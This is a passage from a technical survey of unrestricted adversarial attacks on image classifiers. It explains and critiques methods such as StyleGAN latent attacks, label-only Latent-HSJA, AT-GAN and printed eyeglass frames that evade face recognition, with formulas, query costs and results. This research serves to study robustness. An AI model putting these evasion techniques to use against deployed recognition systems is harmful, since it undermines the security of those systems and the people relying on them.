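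In their experiment with photographs of churches and towers, the search changed the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower" by sharpening roofs, narrowing buildings or turning a tree into a tower. If the edited picture contains a new tower, "tower" may be the correct label. The classifier was also only 71.3% accurate, so its answer for the original photograph was often wrong, and the edit may have corrected it.

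### Changing the styles and noise of a StyleGAN

In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) object to searching $z$ because a small step can change the whole image. They use StyleGAN, which generates detailed photographs and has inner variables that give finer control. StyleGAN passes $z$ through an eight-layer network to produce an intermediate code, then converts the code into style variables that adjust each layer of the image-making network. In a generator trained on bedrooms, the style variables for the first layers control the camera's viewpoint, those for the middle layers control the furniture, and those for the last layers control colours and materials. Separate noise variables add fine random detail.

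The attack changes the style variables $s$, the noise variables $\eta$ or both. Its rule for the styles is

$$s^{t+1} = s^t - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_s L(\theta, G(s^t, \eta^t), k)\big),$$

where $k$ is the target class. In an untargeted attack, $k$ is the class that the classifier considers least likely. The rule for the noise has the same form. This is the sign step of FGSM applied to styles instead of pixels, and it needs white-box access.

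The attack doesn't explicitly limit how far the image can move from its starting point, but it stops as soon as the classifier errs. On LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, untargeted attacks took an average of 6.8 steps with styles and 3.7 with noise. At a step size of 0.004, 6.8 steps can move a style variable by at most about 0.03. The attack reduced accuracy to zero for both an LSUN classifier and a face gender classifier. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) report the same result on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*.

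To edit a real photograph, the attacker first adjusts $s$ and $\eta$ until the generated image closely matches the photograph. Finding latent variables for an existing image is called GAN inversion. Any remaining mismatch, the inversion error, is present before the attack begins.

A related attack on image segmentation uses a generator that draws a scene from a map of labelled regions, which also supplies the true label of every pixel. Ten steps of the attack reduced the attacked network's average pixel accuracy from 67.9% to 2.7%.

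### Human checks and the dispute over coarse changes

Poursaeed and colleagues tested label validity more thoroughly than Zhao and colleagues. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 adversarial LSUN images, and the majority agreed with the intended class for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. In a second test, workers judged 74.7% of unaltered StyleGAN images to be real, compared with 74.3% of noise-based images and 70.8% of style-based ones. The attack therefore reduced realism only slightly compared with unaltered generated images. The workers also saw real photographs, but Poursaeed and colleagues do not report how many of those they judged to be real, so it is unknown how much less realistic the unaltered StyleGAN images looked than photographs.

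The label check covered scenes, cars and cats, but not faces, where an edit is more likely to change the label. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that some women's faces became more masculine and some men lost their beards. A gender classifier whose output changes after such an edit may be responding to a real change in the features that people also use to judge gender.

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, are more cautious. They change only the latent variables that do not determine the label, though they admit that it is often unclear which variables these are. With StyleGAN, they concentrate on the finer styles, which in faces mainly affect colour. Poursaeed and colleagues reply that coarse changes do not alter the label, and give gender as their example. Their LSUN results support this claim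 for scenes, at least over a few small steps, but their observations about faces support Gowal and colleagues.

The 2019 paper also reports breaking a classifier with a certified defence, randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the inputs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 63.1% on clean images to 37.8% on noise-based adversarial images and 21.7% on style-based ones. Like Song and colleagues' attacks on certified networks, this result does not contradict the certificates, which here cover only an $\ell_2$ ball around each image.

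### Latent-HSJA: attacking with labels alone

Commercial services may return only a label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed that labels are enough to estimate a gradient's direction at the decision boundary, where small changes to the input can change the answer. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\hat n = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi_i\, u_i,$$

where each $u_i$ is a small random change, and $\phi_i$ is $+1$ if the changed input gets the label the attacker wants and $-1$ if it does not. Suppose the change $(1.0, 0.2)$ gets the wanted label and $(-0.8, 0.5)$ does not. The estimate is $(0.9, -0.15)$, so the attacker should mainly increase the first number.

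HopSkipJumpAttack, or HSJA, changes pixels. As *Back in Black* (2021) describes it, the attack adds noise to a clean image until the label changes, and then uses binary search to find the boundary between the two images. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, moved the method into the latent space of StyleGAN2, an improved StyleGAN. Their attack, Latent-HSJA, aims to produce a face that looks like person A but that the classifier identifies as person B:

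1. An encoder network converts a photograph of each person into a code of 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers.
2. The search starts from B's code, whose image the classifier already identifies as B.
3. A binary search towards A's code finds a point near the boundary where the classifier still answers B.
4. Small random changes around that point, with the label each one gets, give the estimated direction.
5. The search steps in that direction, moves back towards A's code as far as the label allows, and repeats from step 4 until the queries run out.

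Na and colleagues note that the success rate is always 100%, because the search never leaves the region labelled B. The rate is uninformative because even the starting image, a picture of B that the classifier correctly identifies, counts as a success. The attack works only if the final face looks like A.

They measured this with two automatic scores. SIM, for which they cite work on face recognition, measures similarity, so higher is better. LPIPS is a learned measure of perceptual difference, so lower is better. The table gives results for a classifier that identifies 307 people with 87.8% accuracy.

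| Queries | SIM, HSJA | SIM, Latent-HSJA | LPIPS, HSJA | LPIPS, Latent-HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.538 | 0.665 | 0.313 | 0.164 |
| 1,000 | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.287 | 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728 | 0.797 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895 | 0.819 | 0.029 | 0.049 |

The latent search works better with few queries because its early images are faces instead of noisy mixtures of two photographs. Its results then level off, and by 20,000 queries the pixel search has better results on both scores.

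The comparison favours Latent-HSJA in one respect. Na and colleagues scored its images against StyleGAN2's reconstruction of A, but scored HSJA's images against the photograph itself, so Latent-HSJA's scores leave out the inversion error. They also selected only images whose reconstructions kept the classifier's original label. They found that a result was sometimes unconvincing even when its latent code was very close to A's, and they report no test of whether people recognised A.

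With permission, they also attacked Clarifai's celebrity-recognition service, which covers more than 10,000 people. Each attack took about 20,000 queries and cost about $20 at the quoted price of $0.001 per query. Over five random pairs, the average SIM was 0.694 and the average LPIPS was 0.125. The attack on their own classifier reached roughly the same scores within 1,000 queries.

The attacker may not need a photograph of B. Na and colleagues generated random faces and submitted them to their 307-person classifier. When the generator was trained on the same dataset as the classifier, the classifier assigned at least one of 1,000 faces to each of 242 identities. These faces are not adversarial examples, since they may really resemble the people named, but they can serve as starting points for an attack.

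### Latent geometric chords

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, make three criticisms of Latent-HSJA. GAN inversion loses fine texture and can alter the content of the photograph. The small latent space offers few directions to search, so the attack stalls. The generator works only for the kind of image it was trained on, such as faces.

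Their solution is to use the generator only to calculate a change, and then add that change to the original photograph $x_0$:

$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + G(z) - G(z_s).$$

Here $z_s$ is the photograph's code and $z$ is the edited code. The difference $G(z) - G(z_s)$ is the "chord" of the title. If a pixel is 0.70 in the photograph, 0.62 in the reconstruction $G(z_s)$ and 0.60 in the edited reconstruction $G(z)$, its final value is 0.68, which keeps the edit of −0.02 and removes the reconstruction error of −0.08. When Khine and colleagues used $G(z)$ instead, the images were blurred and their colours distorted.

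In their experiments, $G$ is the decoder of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them, rather than a GAN. They used an existing autoencoder trained on ImageNet and applied it to other scenes and to faces without retraining it. The attack is more like AdvGAN than Song and colleagues' attack because its result is an existing photograph plus a calculated change.

The search, called LGC, estimates the direction of the boundary from labels, as HSJA does. It then looks for the next boundary point on a semicircle whose diameter runs from $z_s$ to the current boundary point. Every point on this semicircle is at least as close to $z_s$ as the current one, so the latent change never grows. Round $t$ uses $30\sqrt{t}$ queries for the estimate, which allows about 60 rounds in 10,000 queries, not counting the queries needed to locate the boundary.

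The table gives average results for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, using 200 pairs of images. SSIM measures structural similarity to the original photograph and equals 1 for identical images.

| Queries | $\ell_2$ change, HSJA | $\ell_2$ change, LGC | SSIM, HSJA | SSIM, LGC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61.9 | 65.9 | 0.449 | 0.701 |
| 2,500 | 49.6 | 41.9 | 0.491 | 0.819 |
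| 5,000 | 37.0 | 24.3 | 0.569 | 0.906 |
| 10,000 | 21.6 | 12.8 | 0.726 | 0.960 |

An $\ell_2$ change of 12.8 in a 224 × 224 colour image is a root-mean-square change of about 0.033 per pixel value, or 8 on the 0–255 scale. Untargeted attacks needed an average change of only 2.4 after 10,000 queries. People probably still see the original class after changes this small, but Khine and colleagues used only automatic measures.

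Their claim to reduce the perturbation by a factor of six holds against CGBA, a pixel attack that made little progress on these targeted tasks and still had an average change of 77.9 after 10,000 queries. The reduction compared with HSJA is a factor of 1.7.

The comparison with Latent-HSJA is harder to interpret. Khine and colleagues report an SIM of 0.9999 on faces after 10,000 queries, compared with 0.811 for Latent-HSJA. Their figures for Latent-HSJA match those published by Na and colleagues, who measured similarity to a reconstruction. Khine and colleagues also describe SIM as "Structural Similarity", so the two papers may not have used the same score.

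Their theoretical argument does not explain the improvement either. They prove that the set of all chords has dimension at most $2k$, where $k$ is the length of the latent code, and conclude that the method can double the dimension of the search space. But in an attack on one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed and only $z$ varies. The possible results are then the decoder's images, all shifted by the same amount, so their dimension is still at most $k$. The gain more plausibly comes from cancelling the reconstruction error.

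Targeted attacks may also need access to the classifier's gradients. They start from an encoded image of the target class, adjusted for the reconstruction error. If the classifier does not assign this image to the target class, Khine and colleagues run up to 50 optimisation steps to lower a cross-entropy loss. They do not say which classifier they use to compute the loss. If it is the attacked one, these steps need its gradients, which an attacker who sees only labels does not have.

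### Evolutionary search over latent codes

Nesmachnow and Toutouh start from random latent codes, as Song and colleagues do, but search with an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. Each code is a list of 100 numbers for MNIST or 80 for CIFAR-10, and a conditional GAN generates an image of the source class from it. The algorithm repeatedly picks the best of three randomly chosen codes as a parent, exchanges segments between parents, adds random changes and keeps the fittest codes.

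To measure fitness, the algorithm needs the classifier's probabilities. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the highest and second-highest class probabilities, and $p_{\text{source}}$ the probability of the source class. The two fitness functions are

$$F_1 = 1 - p_1, \qquad F_2 = 1 - (p_1 - p_2) + 1 - p_{\text{source}}.$$

$F_1$ rewards low confidence in every class. $F_2$ rewards similar probabilities for the top two classes and a low probability for the source class.

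Nesmachnow and Toutouh ran the search 30 times for each class. On MNIST, 35% of all generated digits fooled the classifier with $F_2$ and 24% with $F_1$. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 75% with $F_2$ and 58% with $F_1$. The rates varied widely between classes. With $F_2$, the MNIST classifier misread about 72% of the intended 3s but only 1% of the intended 9s.

These rates are weak evidence of how many of the images are valid attacks. Both functions give higher scores to uncertain classifications than to confident mistakes. Under $F_2$, an even split between the source class and one wrong class scores 1.5, while a mistake made with 99% confidence scores only about 1.02 if the remaining 1% goes to another wrong class. The search may therefore select images that are ambiguous to people too. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people could correctly classify all of the millions of generated images,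 but they describe no test of this. Images from the same run also descend from one another, so many of the counted attacks may be near-copies.

Evolution accounts for only part of the success. A simpler local search made random changes to one code at a time and restarted when it stalled. With the same number of evaluations, it had fooling rates of about 27% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10.

### What each attacker needs

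| Attack | Output needed from the classifier | Starting image | Image-making network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Gradients | None | AC-GAN |
| Zhao and colleagues | Label | Image to edit | GAN and inverter |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | Gradients | None, or a photograph to edit | StyleGAN |
| Na and colleagues | Label | Photograph to imitate and an image of the target class | StyleGAN2 and encoder |
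| Khine and colleagues | Label, possibly gradients for some targeted attacks | Photograph to edit, plus an image of the target class for targeted attacks | General autoencoder |
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | Class probabilities | None | Conditional GAN |

Attacks with less access to the classifier usually need more queries. Poursaeed and colleagues' attack needs fewer than ten gradient steps on average, while the label-only attacks need thousands of queries or more. A service can make label-only attacks harder by charging for queries or limiting them, but this does not stop an attacker who has the classifier's weights.

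Starting from a photograph gives the attacker a known label, but that label is reliable only if the edit is small. The attack by Khine and colleagues stays close to the photograph, so its label is fairly secure, but its images are more like ordinary perturbed images than newly made ones. The attacks by Zhao and colleagues and by Na and colleagues can move further from the photograph, and when they do, the label again depends on what people see in the image.

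The GAN attacks also need a generator suited to the classifier's images. When Na and colleagues used a generator trained on a different collection of faces, 1,000 random images covered 183 of the 307 identities, compared with 242 for the matching generator. Both generators produced faces, so an attacker without a generator for the right kind of object would do much worse.

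## Training the generator itself to fool a classifier

A latent search starts over for every image. Song and colleagues run 100 to 500 steps from each starting code and begin again whenever the result fails to fool the classifier. Generator fine-tuning instead uses a single training run, in which the attacker changes the weights of an ordinary trained generator until most latent codes produce images that the classifier gets wrong. Each further image then requires only one forward pass to turn a latent code into pixels, with no gradients.

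Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights and $\ell$ a loss that is low when the classifier is wrong. The two kinds of attack solve different problems:

$$\text{search: } \min_z \ell(G_\theta(z, y)), \qquad \text{fine-tuning: } \min_\theta \mathbb{E}_{z,y}\big[\ell(G_\theta(z, y))\big].$$

Fine-tuning the generator's weights can also undo what it has learned about drawing the requested class. The attacker therefore needs a second loss term to keep each image in its source class, and the methods differ mainly in their choice of this term.

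### Adversarial generative nets

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained generators to design eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Hand-written rules for keeping the frames inconspicuous had limited success, so they used a discriminator trained on real designs instead. They called the result an adversarial generative net (AGN).

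Each update of the generator combines two gradients. One makes the design look more real to the discriminator, and the other makes the face classifier more likely to err. The algorithm scales both to the length of the shorter one and takes a weighted average:

$$d = \kappa\, d_{\text{real}} + (1 - \kappa)\, d_{\text{fool}}.$$

With $\kappa = 0.25$, fooling the classifier had three times the weight of realism. Training stopped as soon as the attack succeeded and never ran for more than one pass through the data, because longer runs produced conspicuous frames.

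Three of the researchers printed the designs and wore them in front of a camera. On average, the classifiers failed to recognise the wearer in 97% of video frames. Impersonating a particular person was harder and succeeded in an average of 68% of frames, after the researchers had tried up to four people as targets. They also trained sets of generators on photographs of 100 people. Ten of the resulting designs were enough for 92% of people who were not in those photographs to avoid recognition by one network, and 94% by another, so the researchers did not need to train a new generator for each person.

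Sharif and colleagues also made digits from scratch, whereas their eyeglasses cover part of an existing photograph. They fine-tuned ten GANs, one for each digit, against an MNIST classifier with 99.48% accuracy. The classifier misclassified 8.34% of 600,000 generated images. To select recognisable digits, they multiplied the discriminator's realism score by the classifier's probability for the source class and kept the top tenth of the misclassified images, which left 5,004.

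Nobody labelled these images, so their label validity is unknown. The filter is also a poor substitute for human judgement because it relies on the attacked classifier. It favours images that the classifier almost got right.

### The two stages of AT-GAN

AT-GAN, by Wang and colleagues, uses no discriminator during fine-tuning. The first stage trains an AC-GAN with the WGAN-GP loss on real images. The second stage makes a copy of the generator, $G^*$, and changes only the copy's weights. The original generator $G$ stays fixed as a reference, and so does the attacked classifier $f$. For a source class $y$ and a target class $t$, the loss is

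$$L = \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[-\log f(t \mid G^*(z, y))\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\|G(z, y) + \rho - G^*(z, y)\|_2\big].$$

The first term is low when the classifier predicts the target class. The second penalises the distance between the new generator's image and the one the original generator makes from the same code and label. Because $G^*$ cannot predict the small random noise $\rho$, slight departures from the original generator's image add little to the penalty.

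On MNIST, Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Suppose the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.01. The first term is then $-2 \log 0.01 = 9.2$, and raising the probability to 0.9 would reduce it to 0.2. The generator can therefore lower its total loss even if this change moves the image an $\ell_2$ distance of almost 9. That is close to 9.25, the average distance that Sharif and colleagues measured between two training images of the same digit. At these weights, the penalty does not force the generator to keep its new images nearly identical to its old ones. Wang and colleagues note that their targeted digits no longer have the shapes of the originals.

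### AT-GAN against adversarially trained classifiers

Wang and colleagues attacked normally trained networks and networks trained with several forms of adversarial training. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against the strongest form, which they call iterative adversarial training. This form uses multi-step attacks such as PGD.

| Attacked classifier | PGD | Song and colleagues' attack | AT-GAN |
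|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Model A | 5.9 | 84.6 | 91.4 |
| MNIST, Model B | 36.2 | 80.7 | 95.6 |
| MNIST, Model C | 9.6 | 87.8 | 90.0 |
| MNIST, Model D | 81.1 | 44.5 | 99.7 |
| CelebA, small convolutional network | 11.4 | 89.8 | 99.6 |
| CelebA, VGG | 10.7 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 10.5 | 90.6 | 98.5 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, AT-GAN fooled such networks 91.6% to 93.5% of the time, compared with 80.0% to 84.6% for the latent search. Model D is a poor test because PGD already fooled it 81.1% of the time. Against Models A and C, which resist PGD well, AT-GAN's lead over the latent search is only 6.8 and 2.2 percentage points. The latent search did better against some networks with weaker defences. For example, on Fashion-MNIST it fooled a version of Model C trained on single-step attacks 95.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for AT-GAN.

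These are fooling rates, since Wang and colleagues did not ask people to label the images. If fine-tuning had taught the generator to draw the wrong digit, the result would still count as a success in the table. The 84.6% for the latent search on Model A is also a fooling rate, whereas the 85.2% that Song and colleagues reported for their own targeted attack on MNIST measures label validity. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they treated restarts.

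AT-GAN's fine-tuned generator made images that transferred better than the latent search's to an undefended classifier, but not to one with iterative adversarial training. On MNIST, images made against an undefended Model A fooled an undefended Model C 65.3% of the time with AT-GAN and 23.8% with the latent search. When Model C had iterative adversarial training, the rates were 17.2% and 20.1%.

### Why the distributions cannot match

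Wang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect realistic images. Let $p_g$ be the distribution of the original generator's images and $p_a$ that of the fine-tuned generator's. Their first theorem states that if the distance term is below $\varepsilon$ for every code and class, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p_g) \to 0 \quad \text{as} \quad \varepsilon \to 0.$$

The AT-GAN paper's second theorem states that the original generator, if ideally trained, matches the distribution of real data. The paper concludes that AT-GAN's distribution is very close to the real one, so its images should be as realistic and diverse as real data.

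The attack's success contradicts this conclusion. Consider how often the classifier's answer differs from the source class. With ordinary training, Model A gets 0.9% of MNIST test digits wrong and 98.7% of AT-GAN's digits. Suppose, in round numbers, that it errs on 1% of the original generator's images and 98% of the new one's. The two distributions then differ by 0.97 in the probability of a single event. The largest such difference over all events is called the total variation distance, $\delta$, and Pinsker's inequality relates it to the KL divergence:

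$$\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p_g) \ge 2\delta^2 \ge 2 \times 0.97^2 = 1.88 \text{ nats}.$$

A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. Comparing the two error rates directly gives a stronger bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_a \,\|\, p_g) \ge 0.98 \ln\frac{0.98}{0.01} + 0.02 \ln\frac{0.02}{0.99} = 4.4 \text{ nats}.$$

Conversely, if the divergence were only 0.01 nats, the fooling rate could not exceed about 8%. As the divergence approaches zero, the fooling rate must approach the original generator's 1%, so the attack cannot succeed in the limit that the theorem describes.

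The proof is wrong because it assumes that when images are close together, their probability densities are too. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) explain in *Wasserstein GAN* that the KL divergence is usually infinite or undefined when distributions occupy low-dimensional sets. Generated MNIST images occupy such a set, because a generator that takes 100 numbers as input can produce at most a 100-dimensional set of images within the 784-dimensional image space.

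*From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through an example from that paper. One distribution is spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and the other along an identical segment a distance $\theta$ to its right. Each point on one segment is therefore $\theta$ away from the point at the same height on the other. As $\theta$ shrinks, these points get arbitrarily close, yet the KL divergence stays infinite until the segments coincide.

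AT-GAN's penalty limits the Wasserstein distance between the old and new image distributions. Moving each old image to its new counterpart turns one distribution into the other, so the Wasserstein distance is at most the average distance between the paired images. A theorem about this distance would be correct but less useful, since a classifier can label two very close images differently, which is what norm-bounded attacks depend on.

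The second theorem has a separate problem because its proof treats the loss for each class as an ordinary WGAN-GP loss and leaves out the auxiliary classifier. Gong and colleagues found that the auxiliary loss biases an AC-GAN's images, so the original generator may not match the real data even with perfect training.

An attacker needs each generated image to look real, but does not need the generator's distribution to match that of the data. With ordinary training, Model A misclassifies about 90 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. A generator that produced only digits of this kind would have a fooling rate of 100%, and every image would look like real handwriting, but its distribution would be $-\ln 0.009 = 4.7$ nats from that of all real digits.

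### The conflict between realism and attack

Dunn and colleagues faced the same conflict in training. An ordinary GAN loss pushes the generator towards the real distribution, on which a good classifier is rarely wrong, while an attack loss pushes it away. Their method keeps the ordinary loss during fine-tuning and continues to train the discriminator, which therefore compares new images with real ones rather than with the generator's earlier output.

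Their attack loss uses the classifier's scores for each class, here written $f_c(x)$. For untargeted and targeted attacks, it is

$$l_{\text{untargeted}} = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x), \qquad l_{\text{targeted}} = \max_{c \neq t} f_c(x) - f_t(x).$$

The loss is positive until the attack succeeds and negative afterwards. It assumes that the image really shows the source class $y$, which Dunn and colleagues later checked with human judges.

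They measured the conflict by scaling the gradients of the ordinary loss and the attack loss to length 1 and taking their inner product, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Random directions in a space this large would rarely have an inner product above 0.001 in magnitude. When they trained a generator from scratch on both losses, the inner product moved towards −1, so progress on one loss increasingly undid progress on the other.

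Pretraining reduced the conflict considerably. Dunn and colleagues first trained the generator on the ordinary loss alone, so that it already produced realistic images when fine-tuning began. They reasoned that almost any image has adversarial examples nearby, so a search that starts from realistic images is more likely to find realistic adversarial examples.

They also replaced the sum of the two losses with a product:

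$$l_{\text{finetune}} = s(l_{\text{ordinary}})\, s(l_{\text{attack}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0, \\ 2 + l & \text{if } l > 0. \end{cases}$$

The published formula also includes a margin for the classifier's confidence, which is set to zero. The function $s$ makes the reward for fooling the classifier level off, so the generator gains little by making a wrong classification more confident. If the source class leads by 3 points, the attack factor is 5, and closing the gap lowers it to 2. Once a wrong class leads by 1 point, the factor is 1.37, and extending that lead to 5 points lowers it only to 1.01.

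The product also has a weakness when the discriminator comes from a WGAN, because its scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score would not affect the discriminator's training, but it would make the generator's ordinary loss much more negative. Since $s$ is almost flat there, the incentive for realism would nearly vanish. Dunn and colleagues do not discuss this, but they found that the attack still dominated, with the fooling rate rising quickly to almost 100% while the images became noticeably unrealistic.

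Their remedy was an "attack rate" $\mu$, the probability that the generator trains on the combined loss at a given step instead of the ordinary loss alone. With a higher $\mu$, the generator's outputs fool the classifier more often but look less realistic. They used $\mu = 0.1$.

### Results on certified MNIST classifiers

Dunn and colleagues attacked five certified MNIST networks and used human judges for one of them, Wong and Kolter's. Among the untargeted images that fooled this network, people saw the source class in 80%, up from 66% before fine-tuning. The figure for an undefended network was 90%. These percentages cover only images that had already fooled the classifier, so they do not show what share of all generated images were valid attacks.

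The 80% rate is slightly lower than the 88.8% that Song and colleagues reported for the same certified network, using a similar denominator. Dunn and colleagues call the two rates roughly comparable. For one combination, source class 0 and target class 1, the generator made no successful image in 100 seconds.

They checked that the generator was not copying its training data by picking ten successful images that looked similar to training digits and searching for the nearest real ones. The sample was small and hand-picked, but the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance they found was 0.838, more than eight times the certificates' radius of 0.1.

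Dunn and colleagues also tested about 20,000 images made against each network on the others. Those made against Wong and Kolter's network fooled four other networks 9.0% to 20.2% of the time. This is little evidence of transfer, because people did not see the source class in 20% of such images, so a classifier that always agreed with people would also appear to be wrong on about 20% of them. A fifth network disagreed with the source class on 60.7% of the images, but its rates were 48% to 68% whichever network the images were made to fool, so it probably classifies generated digits poorly in general.

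### BigGAN and ImageNet

The method can start from any pretrained generator, so Dunn and colleagues also applied it to BigGAN, a large generator trained on ImageNet. Training BigGAN from scratch takes about 100,000 steps, but 40 steps of fine-tuning were enough for its images to fool an ImageNet classifier more than 99% of the time in an untargeted attack.

Targeted attacks were harder. After about 100 steps, ResNet-152 typically gave more than 10% of the images the chosen label, such as "slug" or "church". This is far above chance with 1,000 classes. But the Inception score typically fell from 70, slightly better than the best generators of mid-2018, to 12, about the level of WGAN-GP in 2017. Dunn and colleagues speculate that longer fine-tuning would recover some of the lost realism.

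The fall in the score may exaggerate the loss of quality. The Inception score uses a classifier and is higher when that classifier's labels are more varied. If images made for ResNet-152 to label as slugs get the same label from the Inception classifier, the labels become less varied and the score falls, even if people notice no difference. Human labels would show whether the images had really changed, but Dunn and colleagues collected none for ImageNet. Their experiment shows that a large generator can easily be trained to produce images that a classifier gives a chosen label, but it doesn't show that those images keep their intended class.

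### Objections to the earlier generators

Dunn and colleagues criticise AT-GAN on four grounds:

- The penalty for leaving the original image limits the generator's freedom, yet it does not guarantee that an image stays inside a norm ball.
- The attacked classifiers were ad hoc networks, not certified ones.
- Nobody checked whether the images kept their source class.
- The method had not gone beyond MNIST.

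The missing human check is the most serious of these objections, because without it readers can't tell an attack from a badly drawn digit. The last objection is out of date, since Wang and colleagues later added results for clothing and faces, though not for any dataset as varied as ImageNet.

The first objection is right about the form of the loss but overstates its effect. At the weights used on MNIST, the generator can change an image a lot if doing so fools the classifier. The penalty might matter more against a defence that adapts, because a generator tied to its old images can find fewer new errors. Dunn and colleagues report that their generator kept finding errors in a classifier that had trained on the generator's earlier images, but they did not run the same test on AT-GAN.

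Their criticism of adversarial generative nets is less fair. They give the MNIST attack by Sharif and colleagues a success rate of 8.34%, or 0.83% after filtering, and contrast this with their own 80%. But the 8.34% is a share of all generated images, while the 80% is a share of images that had already fooled the classifier. The 0.83% comes from the decision to keep one misclassified image in ten, regardless of how the others looked.

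### What the speed-up costs

Once trained, a fine-tuned generator is very fast. Wang and colleagues measured the time needed to make 1,000 adversarial digits against Model A:

| Attack | Time for 1,000 images |
|---|---|
| AT-GAN | 0.2 seconds |
| FGSM | 0.3 seconds |
| PGD | 1.8 seconds |
| Song and colleagues' latent search | At least 2.5 minutes |

AT-GAN is at least 750 times as fast as the latent search but only nine times as fast as PGD. These figures exclude training time, which Wang and colleagues do not report. If fine-tuning took an hour, an attacker would have to generate about 24,000 images before AT-GAN saved time over the latent search, and more than two million before it did so over PGD.

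Dunn and colleagues claim a speed-up of 400 to 2,000 times over the latent search, based on counting passes through the networks rather than timing them. Each of the search's 100 to 500 steps needs a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the classifier, so the search takes 400 to 2,000 passes in all, while the fine-tuned generator takes one.

Their count also leaves out training. In one untargeted attack, they fine-tuned for 45,000 steps with 100 images per step, or 4.5 million image updates. The same number of updates would be enough for 9,000 to 45,000 latent searches, ignoring restarts and the computation used to train the discriminator. They also trained a separate generator for each target class. Fine-tuning is therefore efficient for someone who needs a very large number of images, such as a defender collecting training data, but not for an attacker who needs one.

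The attacker also gains some secrecy. Training requires the classifier's gradients, but the trained generator makes images without the classifier, so the classifier's operator sees no long series of queries. AdvGAN, which makes norm-bounded perturbations, has the same advantages. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes a successor, GE-AdvGAN, which trains more efficiently and makes perturbations that transfer better.

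### Later fine-tuned generators

Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) later applied AT-GAN to data other than images. Their paper, *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, uses it on a network that identifies people by their walk. The data come from LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, and record the positions of 13 joints over three video frames. Only nine people took part, so the researchers had few recordings to perturb, but a generator could make more. They first presented the work at a 2023 conference.

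They fine-tuned an AC-GAN generator with AT-GAN's loss and added its output to the network's training data. Average robustness to five perturbation attacks improved by between 0.067 and 0.240, where 1 means every attack fails. Accuracy on real recordings rose from 66.5% to 71.5%. Ordinary AC-GAN data raised it to 72.2%, so the gain in accuracy probably came from the extra data rather than the attack.

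Zalameda and colleagues give little evidence about the generated skeletons. They do not report how often the skeletons fooled the network. They measured quality with a version of the Inception score, which fell only from 4.35 to 4.10 after fine-tuning, compared with 8.38 for real data. But they computed the score with one of the two networks they were attacking, so a skeleton that this network confidently assigned to the wrong person could still score well. They also do not report asking people to identify the walkers, which few people could do from three frames of joint positions. Without a reliable human label, the skeletons do not fit the definition of an unrestricted adversarial example.

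The same conflict between realism and attack success arises in diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise in many steps. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) reports that optimising for both at once is often unstable and can sacrifice image quality to raise the success rate. Its method, APA, handles them in separate stages. It first fine-tunes a small set of added weights so that the output stays visually consistent with the original image. It then keeps the weights fixed and searches for an attack on each image by changing the image's latent code or the text prompt, guided by a substitute classifier.

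## Measuring success and realism

An attacker who trades realism for success needs to measure both, and papers use several measures that are easy to confuse. The fooling rate is the share of images that the classifier assigns to a class other than the source class, and it involves no human check. Label validity depends on whether people see the source class in the images, and realism depends on how hard people find it to tell the images from real ones.

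An image can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the attacker asks for a 3 and the generator draws a flawless 8, the image passes as real handwriting but has the wrong label. A 3 covered in grey speckle is still readable as a 3 but doesn't look like a clean scan.

### What each success rate counts

The table compares the success rates in four papers.

| Paper | What counts as a success | Share of which images | What people judged |
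|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | People see the source class | Images that already fool the classifier | The class |
| Dunn and colleagues | People see the source class | Images that already fool the classifier | The class |
| Wang and colleagues | The classifier is fooled | All generated images | Nothing |
| Fazlija and colleagues | The classifier is fooled | All photographs attacked | How modified the image looks |

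None of these figures is a verified success rate over all attempts. AT-GAN's fooling rates are upper limits on that rate, and Song and colleagues' figures exclude failed searches.

For each pair of source and target classes, Dunn and colleagues generated images until 200 had fooled the classifier or 100 seconds had passed. A pair that needs many attempts can therefore score as well as an easy one, unless time runs out before it produces any images.

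### Base rates and the generator's mistakes

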